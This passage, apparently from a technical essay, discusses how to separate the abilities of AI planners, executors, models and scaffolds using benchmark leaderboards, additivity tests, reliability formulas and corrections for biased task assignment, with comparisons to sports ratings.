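The 38% in the first row is unreliable. Of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, so for most runs the statistical model's priors determined the split between model and scaffold. Both model and scaffold varied in the core, but it contained only 10 models and 10 scaffolds. The 95% intervals there are 54–93% for the model, 2–39% for the scaffold and 2–14% for the pair. The test did not clearly establish that some scaffolds are generally better than others (*p* = 0.11).

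Terminal-Bench gives more reliable estimates because more of its models were run in more than one scaffold and most runs made five attempts at each task. The benchmark's creators also ran many models in one fixed scaffold, Terminus 2, which allows an outside check on the ratings. Bulut removed those runs, estimated the models' ratings from the other scaffolds, and compared them with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both figures.

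To find out when the method can be trusted, Bulut also simulated leaderboards of 15 models and 6 scaffolds with known true abilities. The predicted success rates of pairings that had not been run were off by about 5 percentage points when pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.3, and by 14 to 15 points when it was 1.0. Running more of the possible pairings improved the predictions, but adding tasks helped little.

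On the real leaderboards, the errors for held-out runs depended on which parts had appeared in other runs:

| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold both known | 7.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Only one of them known | 11.2 points | 10.9 points |
| Neither known | 11.7 points | 19.6 points |
| Average of the same model's other runs | 7.2 points | 4.9 points |

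The last row covers the same runs as the first. On SWE-bench Verified, using the scaffold's rating was no better than averaging the model's other scores, and on Terminal-Bench it was better by less than a point.

Testing a new pairing of model and scaffold on a few tasks may be a better use of money than refining their separate ratings. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) found that the separate ratings predicted the pair's ability about as well as results on ten randomly chosen tasks did. In Bulut's data, results on 25 tasks chosen to match a run's apparent ability estimated its full score with an average error of 3.2 points.

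The shares in Bulut's table probably don't carry over to planners and executors, because they depend on how much the components in the pool differ. The SWE-bench runs solved anywhere from 0.4% to 79.2% of tasks. A team choosing among several good planners faces much smaller differences, so pair effects will make up a larger share. In the crossed experiment by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues with four commercial models, pair effects and noise together made up half of the variation on SWE-bench Lite, although that figure is for success rates, not log-odds.

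Runs that combine several models would be the most relevant, but Ge and colleagues exclude them. Bulut treats all 23 such runs on SWE-bench Verified as if they used the same "ensemble" model.

### Whether the two abilities simply add

Ge and colleagues conclude that the abilities of the model and the scaffold add, with no extra effect from particular pairings. They hid some of the results and tested how well several formulas predicted them. They scored each formula by the chance that it gives a real success a higher predicted probability than a real failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula that adds the two abilities scored 0.939. A formula with a separate ability for every model-scaffold combination scored only 0.001 higher, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored no higher.

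Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the same leaderboard and found that some scaffold rankings reverse between models. They made nine comparisons, each covering two scaffolds with each of two models, as in a crossed experiment. Six of the nine pair effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In one comparison, the Agentless scaffold beat EPAM's agent when both used GPT-4o but lost to it when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

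The measure that Ge and colleagues use can hardly detect effects specific to a model-scaffold pair. Replacing the sum of the two abilities with the higher of the two gave a score of 0.937, almost the same as the sum's, although it describes a very different relationship. Most of the score comes from knowing which tasks are hard. When a model appears in only one scaffold, its rating can absorb the pair effect, so its runs can't provide evidence against the additive formula.

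The reversal that Liu and colleagues report is also less certain than it looks. According to Bulut's figures, Agentless led by about 12 points with GPT-4o. The pair effect was 15.1 points, so EPAM led by about three with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EPAM's score with Claude is the average of three submissions, all labelled as the same agent and model, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 issues. With the first submission alone, Agentless would have led with both models. The significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not for differences between submissions.

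Bulut's test rejects strict additivity on both benchmarks. In the SWE-bench core, dropping the pair term worsens the fit far more than chance would explain (χ² = 184.9; the significance threshold is 3.84). But the departure from additivity is small enough that adding the ratings still predicts new combinations fairly well. Part of the departure may come from different versions sharing a label, since the pair term includes everything about a run that its two labels don't explain.

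The two findings are compatible, because pair effects can be small compared with differences between models and still large compared with differences between scaffolds. In the SWE-bench core, the variances are 5.11 for models, 0.85 for scaffolds and 0.31 for pairs. If all three follow bell curves, the chance that two scaffolds change places when the model changes is

arccos[0.85/(0.85 + 0.31)] / π = 24%.

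The same formula with 5.11 in place of 0.85 gives an 11% chance that two models swap ranks between two scaffolds. Bulut observed this in 2 of 15 comparisons, or 13%. So a team can mostly trust the ranking of models to hold across scaffolds, but about one in four comparisons between scaffolds would come out differently with another model.

Ge and colleagues caution that abilities may stop being additive as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. Developers already train some planners this way. Conductor, the trained planner that Wu and Lu tested, lost nearly all its lead over an untuned planner when the executors changed.

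### More partners or more tasks

Hardy and colleagues studied how reliably leaderboards rank agents, using 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone.

For planners tested on *n* tasks with each of *k* executors, their formula becomes

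reliability = *A* / (*A* + *D*/*k* + *H*/*n* + *E*/(*nk*)).

*A* is the variance of the planners' ratings, and *D* is the variance of the pair effects. *H* measures how much the planners' relative standing varies from task to task, and *E* is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks the last two terms but doesn't change *D*/*k*. If *A* is 1 and *D* is 0.5, reliability with one executor can't exceed 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. Four executors raise the limit to 0.89.

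In Hardy and colleagues' data, increasing the number of tasks to infinity would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues compared frontier models, which are probably closer in ability than the models in Bulut's data, some of which date from 2023. A change of scaffold can more easily reorder models that are close in ability, so their results don't necessarily contradict Bulut's finding that the model matters most.

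A team that will deploy one of the pairings it has tested can therefore rely on the ranking of those pairings much sooner than on separate ratings of planners and executors. It needs the separate ratings only when it wants to replace one component or predict how an untested pairing will perform.

### How selective assignment makes a strong executor look weak

Many planners choose their own executors. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the planner picks an executor for each subtask using a list of the executors' abilities, costs and tools. People make similar choices when they design a pipeline. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that turned results from physics into computer-checked proofs. The most capable models wrote the proofs, and cheaper ones searched the library and tidied up.

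In the invented figures below, two executors share 100 easy and 100 hard subtasks. The strong executor succeeds on 90% of easy subtasks and 60% of hard ones, and the weak executor on 80% and 40%.

| Assignment | Executor | Easy subtasks solved | Hard subtasks solved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner chooses | Strong | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 66% |
| Planner chooses | Weak | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% |
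| Random | Strong | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75% |
| Random | Weak | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% |

When the planner chooses which executor gets each task, the strong executor scores six points lower than the weak one, although it is better at both kinds of task. Random assignment gives both executors the same mix of tasks, and the strong one then scores 15 points higher.

Selecting which tasks reach an executor can also make it look better than it is. In the project that Lu and colleagues describe, a cheap agent often searched for a feasible route first, and the expensive proof writer started only after a route was found. The proof writer's success rate then excludes the tasks for which no route was found.

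If the log records how hard each subtask was, the regression can correct for the uneven mix of subtasks. But the planner writes the subtasks, so many of them occur only once, and the regression can't separate a subtask's difficulty from the executor's ability using a single attempt. Logs from everyday use have this problem even for whole tasks, unlike benchmarks, where every planner-executor pairing normally attempts every task. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) names query difficulty and routing strategy among the factors that distort comparisons based on agents' logs.

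A team doesn't have to assign everything at random if the planner chooses executors with known probabilities, none of them zero. Suppose that, in the top half of the table, the planner gave the strong executor each easy subtask with probability 0.2 and each hard one with probability 0.8. Dividing the successes by these probabilities gives 18/0.2 + 48/0.8 = 150 out of 200, or 75%. The same calculation for the weak executor gives 64/0.8 + 8/0.2 = 120, or 60%. These are the rates under random assignment. If the planner never gave the weak executor a hard subtask, no calculation could show how it would have done on those.

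A small random sample can also be combined with a large ordinary log. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove that a randomised experiment, together with replays of each model on stored inputs, is enough to compare models fairly. Adding the log can make the estimates more precise. In a test on summaries with 2,000 log entries, the best method that used the log made better recommendations than the experiment alone when there were 20 randomised results, but slightly worse ones when there were 200. The proof covers only single responses, so it doesn't apply directly to a planner that reacts to its executors' reports.

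Wu and Lu point out that a planner decides both how to divide a task and how to have each part handled, and that a single reward for the outcome does not separate the two decisions. Assigning executors at random takes the second decision away from the planner. Runs with random assignment are therefore the right ones for rating executors, but a planner's full rating has to come from runs in which it made both decisions.

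### Where the comparison with sport holds and fails

The comparison holds for the basic problem, because a planner's rating can be separated from an executor's only if they sometimes work with other partners. If the two always work together, the penalty determines how their combined rating is divided between them.

Coaches also choose their line-ups selectively, but a basketball regression can adjust for strong opponents because the same opponents play many other games. When a planner writes a subtask for a single run, the regression can't adjust for the subtask's difficulty in this way because no other run includes it.

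In another respect, agents are easier to rate than people, because an evaluator can change a planner at will and repeat the same tasks. If two planners have never shared an executor, the evaluator can run both with the same one. A comparison using only one shared executor is imprecise, though. If planner-executor pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, they alone give the comparison a standard error of 0.71, or about 18 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. Using four shared executors halves this standard error.

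One model can also fill both roles, as in some of the pairings in *PEAR*. It then needs two ratings, because a good planner may be a mediocre executor. If a log contains only pipelines with the same model in both roles, the planner and executor columns are identical, and the regression can estimate only the sum of each model's two ratings. Separating the ratings requires some mixed pairings, and a complete crossed design includes all of them.

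Version changes are a bigger problem for rating agents than for rating athletes, who change gradually. An agent can change overnight under the same label, as EPAM's submissions show. When Bulut predicted new runs of a combination already in the data, the 95% intervals contained the true ability only 58% of the time. Lu and colleagues replaced older models with newer releases during their project, so later success rates may also reflect easier or harder stages of the work. An evaluator should rate each known version separately and regularly rerun a fixed pairing on a fixed set of tasks to detect some of the unannounced changes.

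A rating fitted to a player's or an agent's work with past partners may not hold with new ones. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) suggests fitting a rating only to data from before a player changes teams, then checking it against what happened afterwards. An evaluator can test agent ratings the same way, by fitting them to all runs from before a planner got a new executor and seeing how well they predict the runs that followed.

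Even accurate ratings only measure how components perform over many runs, so they aren't enough to identify which one caused a particular failure. In the invented company accounts case, always blaming the executor because of its lower rating would be wrong for the 10 failures in which the planner named the wrong year's report.
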